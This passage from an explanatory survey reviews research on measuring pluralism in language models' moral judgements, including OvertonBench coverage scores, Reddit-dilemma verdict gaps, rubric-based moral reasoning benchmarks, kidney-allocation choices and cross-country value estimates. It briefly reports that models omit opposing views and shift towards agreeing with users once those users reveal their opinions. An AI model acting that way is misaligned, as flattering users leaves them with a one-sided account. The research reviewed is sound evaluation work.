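A single reply that presents several views has no distribution to compare. Researchers instead compare the set of views in the reply, *O<sub>M</sub>*, with the set that people hold or regard as defensible, *O<sub>H</sub>*. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

coverage = |*O<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *O<sub>H</sub>*| / |*O<sub>H</sub>*|, validity = |*O<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *O<sub>H</sub>*| / |*O<sub>M</sub>*|.

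Suppose people hold six views of the memoir lie, and a model lists ten, five of which match theirs. Its coverage is 83% (five of six) and its validity is 50% (five of ten). A model can increase its coverage by listing every view it can think of, but each view that nobody holds lowers its validity.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertonBench, which tests coverage by asking people whether a reply represents them. The team recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants went through three steps for each question.

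1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated how well each of eight models' replies represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 on average, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covers. Because the groups come from participants' votes, the researchers didn't need a list of values or a language model to decide which views count as different.

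The question about gun control produced six viewpoints. If a reply represents only the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position, it covers two of the six and scores 0.33. A weighted version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, so the same reply scores 0.66. The unweighted score is closer to Overton pluralism, while the weighted one penalises a model less for leaving out very rare views.

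The eight models averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169 unweighted, so the replies represented more than one group on average. But satisfying only the largest group on every question would score 0.524 weighted, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. Combining the best parts of all eight models' results would still leave about 31% of the viewpoints uncovered. The rankings also varied by subject, with o4-mini first on the political questions and last by weighted score on the others.

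The absolute scores depend on where the researchers set the threshold. If four people in a group give ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3, three of them feel mostly represented, but their average of 3.75 counts as a failure. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed little with other thresholds, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how pluralistic any one model is. Small groups also add noise. Each question had about 60 participants, so the score for a view held by 5% of them may depend on three people's ratings. OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for including views that nobody holds.

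Collecting new ratings for every model is expensive, so the team tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. Given a participant's written opinion and some of their ratings of other replies, Gemini's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the mean of the participant's other ratings was off by 0.70, so Gemini added little. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, but this averages checks in which Gemini's predictions replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks first on the predicted scores and seventh on the human ones.

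The human scores for those questions were close together, from 0.22 to 0.36, so small errors could easily change their order. But developers often want to compare models whose scores are just as close. Fu and colleagues also used a judge model to score replies to these 60 questions, and small differences in such scores are weak evidence that one model covers more views than another.

Other coverage tests define the set of views differently. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when users revealed their own opinions, because models shifted towards agreeing with them. A model that passes a test with neutral questions may therefore leave out opposing views once a user has stated an opinion. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*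 (2026) compares models' texts with individual human responses instead of predefined categories, so it can find details that a list of opinions would miss.

### Matching ratings with different reasons

A model can match people's ratings without attributing the same motives to the person it is judging. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked 867 people and five models about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these cases in the same order as people did, but they described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly related to judgements of the doctor's character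 than they were in people.

These differences would matter if the case changed. Someone who suspects the doctor of trying to ruin a rival may judge the report to the newspaper much less favourably after learning that the rival would lose their job, while a model that attributes the report only to public spirit may not. Researchers couldn't detect this from ratings of the original cases. In the memoir case, a model could likewise match the 30% who call the lie wrong but give the wrong reasons for their objection. To check this, researchers would need to collect people's reasons as well as their verdicts and measure how many of those reasons the model gives.

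## What tests on moral dilemmas have found

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters give verdicts with reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared these verdicts and reasons with those of ten language models. The study included contested posts, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had used only Reddit posts that nearly everyone judged alike when they built ETHICS.

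### Verdicts on Reddit dilemmas

The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and the direct replies to them. Models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, so they might recognise a post and repeat the forum's verdict. To make this less likely, the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the same model did not identify as coming from the forum in any of three attempts. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas with 32 human judgements each, or 51,776 in total. Each judgement has a verdict ("acceptable" or "unacceptable") and a rationale.

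The retelling also reduced the models' tendency to side with the narrator. On the original posts, they matched people well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90% condemned the narrator. On the retold versions, they matched people about equally well in both cases.

The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus; and DBRX Instruct, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5 72B. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The team measured the gap between the model's and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts, which here equals the total variation distance. The average gap ranged from 23 percentage points for o1 to 34 for DBRX. A "council" that pooled answers from all the models had a gap of 22 points. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain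 age and gender gave a gap of 27 to 29 points.

The gap between models and people depended heavily on how much people agreed with each other. It was small when more than 90% of people gave the same verdict. When only 50% to 60% did, the gap was about 34 percentage points for the OpenAI models and 31 for the council. If people split evenly over a dilemma, a 31-point gap means that the models gave one verdict about 81% of the time.

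The averages are hard to interpret without a comparison, so the table shows the gap, in percentage points, that three imaginary models would have at the middle of each band.

| Consensus level | Always splits 50–50 | Always gives the majority verdict | Matches the population, measured from 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
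| 0.8–0.9 | 35 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 8 |

The last column gives the gap expected from sampling noise alone between two samples of 32. The bands contain almost equal numbers of dilemmas, so a model that split 50–50 on every dilemma would have an average gap of 25 points, as would a model that always sided with the majority. Of the ten models tested, only o1 and o3-mini had a smaller average gap. The breakdown by consensus is much more informative than the average because it shows that the models fail mainly by being too one-sided on contested dilemmas.

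The human judgements have weaknesses too. Russo and colleagues note that the forum is in English, probably reflects Western norms, and attracts people who are comfortable discussing their lives in public. Commenters can also read earlier replies, so 32 comments are not 32 independent opinions. And the models judged retellings of the posts that the commenters had read in the original. In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions agreed on 86–92% of questions about the story, but their verdicts could still have differed, because GPT-4o-mini may have left out details that were decisive for some commenters.

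It is also unclear which verdict was more common. The published paper reports that 63% of comments condemned the narrator and 27% supported them, but the preprint, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), reverses these figures. The preprint also reports that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" in contested cases, which matches the forum's general leaning only if the preprint's figures are correct.

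### Which values people and models mention

To compare reasons, the team used Kaleido to label the values in every rationale. This produced 3,783 different expressions, including "emotional well-being of your brother". An algorithm grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters, but these overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a measure of separation where 1 is best. GPT-4o-mini named the clusters and removed redundant ones. Five people then merged categories and moved misplaced expressions, and four of them arrived at the same list of 60 values.

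The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models weren't using unusual reasons, but they relied on the common ones much more than people did. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

People and models differ less within a single dilemma. The normalised entropy of the values mentioned averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, these scores are equivalent to about ten equally common values for people and six or seven for models. The difference in the totals is much larger, probably because people bring up different values in different dilemmas, while models keep returning to autonomy and care.

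These figures describe many answers taken together. A single commenter may mention only two or three values, and the variety comes from having many commenters. A model that gives similar reasons 32 times will look narrow even if each of its replies mentions as many values as a typical comment.

Near-synonyms may also explain some of the difference. The list has separate entries for autonomy and freedom, for well-being and welfare, and for care, compassion and nurturing, so people may seem to hold more values than a model just because their wording varies more. The printed list has only 59 names and omits honesty, although honesty is in both top tens. It is plausible that models repeat a few reasons, but the exact percentages depend on a list whose entries overlap.

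### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues tried to make the models' answers more varied with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. The method gives the model a different set of priorities each time it answers and requires no retraining.

1. The researchers count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human rationales. These shares form an overall profile, *G*<sub>0</sub>.
2. They fit a separate profile *G<sub>t</sub>* for each topic *t*, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1: *G<sub>t</sub>* ~ Dirichlet(*αG*<sub>0</sub>).
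3. For each dilemma, they draw as many individual profiles from its topic as there are human judgements. Each profile lists a few values with weights that add up to 1.
4. They put each profile in a prompt and tell the model to judge the dilemma entirely by it.
5. They compare the share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's.

In the memoir case, a profile with weights of 0.5 for honesty, 0.3 for respect and 0.2 for loyalty would probably lead the model to condemn the lie, while one with 0.6 for compassion and 0.4 for harmony would probably lead it to excuse the lie.

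A larger *α* keeps topics closer to the overall profile. Under the Dirichlet distribution, a value's share varies between topics with a standard deviation of √(*g*(1 − *g*)/(*α* + 1)), where *g* is its overall share. For autonomy, with an overall share of 5.5%, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points when *α* is 10 and 3 points when *α* is 50.

The method reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most contested band. The method did not guarantee this, because a model could have kept its usual verdict and used the values in the profile to justify it. The ten most common values also fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of the models' value mentions, which is less surprising because the prompts supplied the values.

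The 8-point figure is the best of five settings. With *α* at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the average gaps on the same dilemmas were 18.2, 13.7, 8.0, 11.6 and 14.2 points. In a fairer test, on 300 dilemmas that had played no part in building the list of values, the gap still fell from 24 points to 11. In the first test, setting *α* to 50 kept the topic profiles fairly close to the overall one, yet the gap was still about 8 points smaller than the council's. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from varying the model's priorities in a generally human-like way, with little information about the topic.

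Most users see only one reply, so the team also combined several profiles into a single answer that presents different perspectives. One hundred people each compared such answers with ordinary ones for five dilemmas. They rated the combined answers 0.35 points more pluralistic on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but in 500 independent comparisons, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

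### A gap smaller than chance would produce

The 5-point gap in the most contested band is surprisingly small, because it is only half the noise floor of about 10 points.

The profiles come from the same people whose verdicts the model is supposed to match, but this overlap is unlikely to explain the result. A profile depends only on the topic, so it contains little information about how people divided over a particular dilemma. Even complete information about the verdicts would not be enough to explain the result. If a model knew exactly what share of the 32 commenters had approved, and answered "acceptable" with that probability, 32 independent answers would still miss the commenters' share by about 7 points on average.

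The model's share must therefore have varied less than the share from 32 independent answers would, unless the team measured the gap differently. They used ten random seeds when they tested *α*, and may have pooled the answers from all ten runs before comparing them with people's, which would remove most of the chance variation on the model's side. But the paper describes averaging the gaps from the different runs, which would not have this effect. Or they may have compared average shares for the whole band, so that errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

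With the chance variation removed, a gap of 5 points would be easy to achieve. Between 40% and 60% of people approve of each act in this band, so a model that always split 50–50 would never be more than 10 points off and would be off by about 5 on average, even though its answers would not reflect which way people leaned. To find out whether profiling captures that leaning, researchers could check whether the model's approval rate is higher for the contested acts that more people approved of.

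The 11-point result for the 300 new dilemmas is above the noise floor, so it is better evidence for the method than the 5-point figure.

### Six categories against sixty

Russo and colleagues also built profiles from six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. In one version, they used GPT-4 to assign each of the 60 values to a foundation. In the other, they scored the rationales with a dictionary of more than 3,000 words. Neither version improved on the existing baselines, and the team concludes that the more specific values guide a model better.

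This is unsurprising, because "care" could lead a model either to excuse the daughter's lie, which spares her father's feelings, or to condemn it, since he may waste his savings. A profile that names compassion or honesty is a clearer guide. Profiles drawn from six categories also resemble each other more, so they are less likely to make the model's verdicts vary.

But the comparison changes more than the number of categories. The 60 values came from these rationales, while the foundations came from a psychological theory and don't include honesty. Word counting also detects foundations poorly, as Oliver and colleagues found with chatbots' justifications. A better test of the number of categories would merge the 60 values into 30, 15 and 6 groups, using the same data each time, and compare all the versions on new dilemmas. It should also include profiles with randomly chosen values, since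 these did nearly as well as selected ones in most of the VISPA tests.

### Asking models to list considerations

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests models' reasoning rather than their verdicts. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, 500 of them public. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, which is a checklist of weighted points that a good analysis should make. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks which points a model's analysis covers. Leading models score only about 60–75%.

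Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underestimate the models. The philosophers had to list everything that matters in a case, while the models wrote an ordinary analysis, which naturally leaves some points out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 cases, the judge found the following shares of the philosophers' points, by weight.

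| Model | Points in its rubric | Points in its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Two small models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first column, which is suspicious. The judge only had to decide whether a rubric expressed the same underlying point, and a general entry such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" may count as a match for many specific points. A stricter comparison, based on sentence similarity, found no close match in the models' rubrics for 46.5% of the philosophers' points. Sentence similarity misses some real matches, so the true coverage is probably between the two estimates.

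The models also included points that the philosophers had not. For 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, Zhu and Lazar counted the points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics for a case. The models' rubrics had 5,748 such points and the philosophers' had 2,542, a ratio of 2.26, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that favoured the philosophers. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, at 4.44. It also wrote the longest rubrics and was the judge model that identified the unmatched points. Length doesn't fully explain the models' higher counts, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics were about as long as the philosophers' and its ratio was still 1.63.

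The models' extra points are mostly advice about how to reason. Nearly half concern practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion, and another 14% concern uncertainty. On consequences, duties, rights and roles alone, the models have 1,448 extra points and the philosophers 1,330, a ratio of 1.09. The philosophers more often named consequences specific to a case. For example, in a dilemma about whether to write an article celebrating a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, they noted that the other members may be blameless. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

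They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. MoReBench's instructions require points that most good answers would include, and GPT-5.4 judged that 44% broke this rule. Models then rewrote them. For example, a point about leaving a therapist "with an unclear path forward" became one about the practical implications of refusing medication. After the rewriting, average scores rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

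The new wording fits the instructions better but is coarser. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the rewritten rubrics, almost the same as GPT-5.4 at 89.9%. A benchmark that accepts any mention of practical implications can show that a model can identify the main issues, but not whether it would raise a less obvious consideration that only one philosopher in five would mention. A test of pluralism should reward answers that include such considerations.

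### Naming a consideration and relying on it

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because Russo and colleagues asked for a verdict with a concise explanation, while Zhu and Lazar asked for a full list of considerations. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 18 percentage points more of the philosophers' considerations in its rubric than in its ordinary analysis, which suggests that models recognise considerations they don't mention when they give a verdict. Part of that difference may come from the judge's more lenient question about the rubrics. A direct test would give the same model the same Reddit dilemmas, ask for a short judgement in some sessions and a full list in others, and label both using the same set of values.

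A model can mention a consideration without relying on it. For example, it can list the father's savings among the reasons against the daughter's lie but give the same verdict whether or not he plans to spend them.

Studies of kidney allocation can detect this, because they change the facts of a case and record whether the choice changes. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a single kidney, and varied features such as age, drinking and number of dependents. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. They agreed less reliably about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. Reversing the order in which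 the patients were described changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 36% of cases.

The models also gave the features different weights. In a second experiment, the patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but some chose an older patient over a younger one who drank often and had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Such a model may recognise every feature, but the others affect its choice only when the patients are equal on the dominant one. The weights also depended on the format. GPT-4o normally put drinking first, but it put age first when each question came in a separate conversation.

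### More decisive than people

People in the kidney study went against the majority's choice 17.3% of the time, while models did so 0.2–6.2% of the time. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often and models very rarely. Other wordings, such as "both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference for most models.

A similar pattern appeared in dilemmas about driverless cars. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked millions of people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, put such dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in some other preferences. The models' preferences also tended to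 be more extreme than people's. In a later study of 52 models, Takemoto and a colleague found that larger open models were closer to people, but updating a model did not consistently bring it closer.

These comparisons compare one model with the average of many people. If 70% of people would always spare the larger group and 30% would always spare the smaller one, the population has only a moderate preference, and a model that always spares the larger group is no more extreme than most individuals. The same applies to the kidney comparisons, since people in the repeated surveys usually made the same choice each time. A decisive model may resemble one person but is still a poor guide to how a population divides.

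Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy in predicting new decisions, though a simple decision tree reached 77.6%. After training with the coin-flip option, the models did express indecision, but usually not where the people had. This is a hard test because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, so even a model that flipped the coin exactly as often as people did could not predict which people would flip it.

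### Judging a patient responsible

A later study by three of the same researchers found that newer models were indecisive instead. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Seven were run both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. The models had to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Both patients had the same prospects, but one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs before the diagnosis. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2% gave it to the patient with the habit, and the rest decided randomly. Most of the models decided randomly nearly every time.

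The models still rated such patients as responsible for their behaviour, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale in a similar scenario, compared with 4.42 for people. But they agreed much more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide on that basis, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. In their written reasoning, models that chose randomly usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. That reasoning fits the ratings, though it may not be what produced the choice.

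The models therefore identified a consideration but did not base their choices on it. Their choices did depend, however, on whether the patients could have known the risks of the habit. Without extended reasoning, the models favoured the other patient 37.4% of the time when both patients had known the risks, but 12.6% of the time when neither could easily have found out. People's answers hardly depended on this.

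Hosseini and colleagues tried other wordings for the random option, including "flip a coin", and conclude that the contrast with the first study comes from the scenarios. In the first study, the patients differed in features that the models treated as acceptable grounds for choosing, such as age. Here, the only difference was one that the models treated as unfair to use, so choosing at random reflected a firm principle rather than hesitation.

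The models were still much more uniform than people. A model that chooses at random has a total variation distance of 0.71 from the human answers. The exceptions were not closer to the human pattern in every respect. GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to people overall, chose the patient with the harmful habit in about 20% of trials, and Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to the other patient almost every time.

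The models' answer is a badly wrong estimate of public opinion, but it may be defensible as advice to a hospital, because there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets treatment. Hosseini and colleagues worry that a doctor who agrees with a model about responsibility may wrongly expect to agree with it about the decision too.

### How context changes the verdict

A model that agrees with people about one version of a case may disagree with them about another. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to achieve something good, and changed each description in up to three ways. One change spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the narrator. For example, in a dilemma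 about killing a gang leader to save hostages, the hostages could become "your family".

The study covered 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B. In the original versions, 19 of them usually kept to the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it after each kind of change, typically by 5–15 percentage points. Models that were strict in the original versions shifted about as much as the others.

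A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. Most models responded most to explicit benefits, but people responded least to them, shifting by 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 after a vivid description and 12.2 when the case involved someone close to them. The order for people is uncertain. If a quarter of the participants (33 people) saw each version of a dilemma, the standard error is about 12 points for the shift on one dilemma and nearly 3 points for the average over all 20.

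Sauter and Schirmer also report that models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their answers as people did when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini matched the human answer in 65% of the original cases, while OpenHermes 2.5, a small model based on Mistral 7B, matched it in only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely when benefits were made explicit (a rank correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini) and when descriptions were made vivid (0.61, compared with 0.50). With 20 dilemmas and such imprecise estimates of the human shifts, differences this small could easily be chance. Still, a model that agrees with people on the original case may shift differently from them, which is a good reason to test several versions of each case, as Haas and colleagues recommend.

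The researchers could also reduce or increase the effect of the context by steering Llama 3.1 8B's activations, as VISPA does for values, but this lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 1–3 percentage points. A developer could use this to make a legal assistant less responsive to family ties, for example. But the developer would first have to decide how much it should matter that the hostages are the user's own family, and people disagree about that as well.

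## Representing countries, languages and social groups

Most of the tests on dilemmas compared a model with everyone who answered, taken together. A population's answers are a weighted average of the answers of the groups within it:

*P*(*y*) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *w<sub>g</sub>P<sub>g</sub>*(*y*).

Here *P<sub>g</sub>*(*y*) is the share of group *g* that gives answer *y*, and *w<sub>g</sub>* is the group's share of the population. Errors in different groups can therefore cancel. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model reversed the views of two equally sized groups and still matched the whole population.

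Errors can also cancel between groups of different sizes. A model that overestimates approval of the daughter's lie by 5 points among 90% of a population, and underestimates it by 45 points among the other 10%, is exactly right overall. A small group's error can go unnoticed even if nothing cancels it. If a model is 60 points off for a group that makes up 2% of the population and right about everyone else, its overall error is only 1.2 points. But a model that matches every group and weights them correctly must also match the whole population.

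The formula only works if everyone belongs to exactly one group. Adding up results for women and for Catholics would count Catholic women twice and leave out men who aren't Catholic. Researchers also have to choose how to summarise results across groups. An average over all answers mostly reflects the large groups. Weighting every group equally avoids this, but gives noisy results from small groups as much influence as reliable ones. Reporting the worst result shows the most serious failure, but it may pick out a group whose result is poor only by chance.

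### Comparing models with the average American

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Most of the behaviours violate one of six moral foundations. In a fairness example, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam, and in a loyalty example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The human ratings used for comparison came from a nationally representative American survey that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015.

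The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The difference was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones.

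This average combines different groups. Liberals typically put more weight on care and fairness, so a model that weights them more than the average does may be closer to liberal Americans, or may weight them even more than liberals do. Kirgis compared the models only with the overall average, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities. The human ratings are also about ten years older than the models, and Kirgis notes that the study can't show which stage of training caused the differences.

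The direction of the difference may also depend on the questionnaire. *AI Psychometrics* compared earlier models with politically moderate Americans on the standard moral foundations questionnaire, and found that the models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than people did. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' choices were highly sensitive to small changes of format, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A developer should therefore repeat a comparison with several questionnaires and formats before concluding that a model leans towards one group.

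### Estimating moral values in 48 countries

Kirgis asked models for their own judgements. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested whether models can predict other people's. The researchers asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the predictions with 90,802 people's answers, adjusted to match each country's age and sex distribution.

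The GPT models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated people's concern for equality and purity in most countries. Because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when averaged, pooling the 48 countries would have made the models look more accurate than they were.

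The models may have underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations because the researchers had asked in English about people who speak other languages. To check, they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and questioned the models in those languages too. The underestimation persisted. It also appeared with a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. The main survey took place online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. The models tested were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini Pro, and newer ones may do better.

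Zewail and colleagues call these errors stereotyping, but a stereotype can make groups look either more different or more alike than they are. Suppose people in one country average 4.2 on a five-point scale of moral concern and people in another average 3.4. A model that estimates these averages as 3.9 and 3.7 reduces the difference from 0.8 to 0.2. If the second country had the higher average, underestimating the first and overestimating the second would increase the difference.

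### Flattening and caricature

Flattening means making groups look more alike than they are, and caricature means exaggerating their differences. The table gives invented shares of people in two countries who accept the daughter's lie, and three ways a model could get them wrong.

| Source of the answers | Country A | Country B | Difference (A − B) | Error in each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% | 20 points | – |
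| Flattening model | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Caricaturing model | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 10 points |
| Reversing model | 50% | 70% | −20 points | 20 points |

The first two models have the same error in each country, although one removes the difference and the other doubles it. The usual distance measures would therefore rate them about equally. To tell them apart, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries. For country *c* and question *q*, with *P̄<sub>q</sub>* as the equally weighted average over countries, they compute

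CD = mean over *q* and *c* of JS(*P<sub>c,q</sub>*, *P̄<sub>q</sub>*),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They then divide the model's CD by people's. A result below 100% indicates flattening, and a result above 100% indicates caricature. In the table, the flattening model scores 0% and the caricaturing model about 420%. The score for doubled differences is so high because this divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference.

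The researchers tested four open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3.5-27B, on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and on a personality test in three. For each country, they simulated 300 people with each of three kinds of prompt. When the prompt said only where the person was born and lived, the models exaggerated the differences between countries, with scores from 184% to 501%. Profiles expanded from one-line character sketches to fit people of that country reduced the differences, with scores from 44% to 99%. Detailed profiles of personality, beliefs and lifestyle reduced them the most, with scores from 14% to 59%. If all the differences had shrunk or grown in the same proportion, a score of 14% would mean that they were a little over a third of their real size, and 501% a little over twice.

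The detailed profiles were usually also the most accurate for each country, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the prompt that preserved the differences between countries least. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well those differences are preserved, because real countries differed much less from each other than the models differed from people. On the World Values Survey questions, using the average human answers from all six countries for every country would have produced less than a tenth of the models' typical error. This would have been more accurate than any of the models, even though it removes all differences between countries.

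The design of the prompts probably explains part of the result. As Chae and colleagues point out, the traits in the detailed profiles came from the same list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar personalities and beliefs. The country-only prompt was the same for all 300 simulated people in a country, which may have made their answers too uniform. Uniform answers can either exaggerate or hide differences between countries. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives each country's most common answer will produce 100% and 0%. If the shares are 90% and 60%, it will produce 100% for both.

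The measure also does not reflect the direction of differences between groups. The reversing model in the table scores exactly 100%, as would the model that swapped Wu and Bodhwani's two groups. A developer should therefore check the error for each group, the size of the differences between groups, and whether the model puts the groups in the right order.

Another test is to ask questions on which groups agree. Suppose 90% of people in both countries say it is wrong to spend a parent's savings without asking. A model that gives 92% for one country and 70% for the other shows a difference that doesn't exist, probably because of a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including such questions whenever researchers ask a model to take a group's perspective, because its answers to them should hardly change. For these questions, a developer should report the model's difference in percentage points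 rather than divide it by the human difference, since dividing by a number close to zero can make a small error look large. Human samples from each country will also differ slightly by chance.

### What a label reveals about a person

Even correct figures for a group may be a poor guide to its members. If a share *p* of a population accepts the daughter's lie, the variation in people's answers splits into variation within groups and variation between them:

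*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *w<sub>g</sub>p<sub>g</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>g</sub>*) + Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *w<sub>g</sub>*(*p<sub>g</sub>* − *p*)².

If 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group give the same answer about the lie, the total variance of 0.25 is made up of 0.16 within the groups and 0.09 between them, so 64% of the variation is within the groups. With groups at 60% and 40%, the share is 96%. In this second case, two random people from the same group would disagree 48% of the time, and two people from different groups 52% of the time, so knowing someone's group would give a model almost no information about what that person thinks of the lie.

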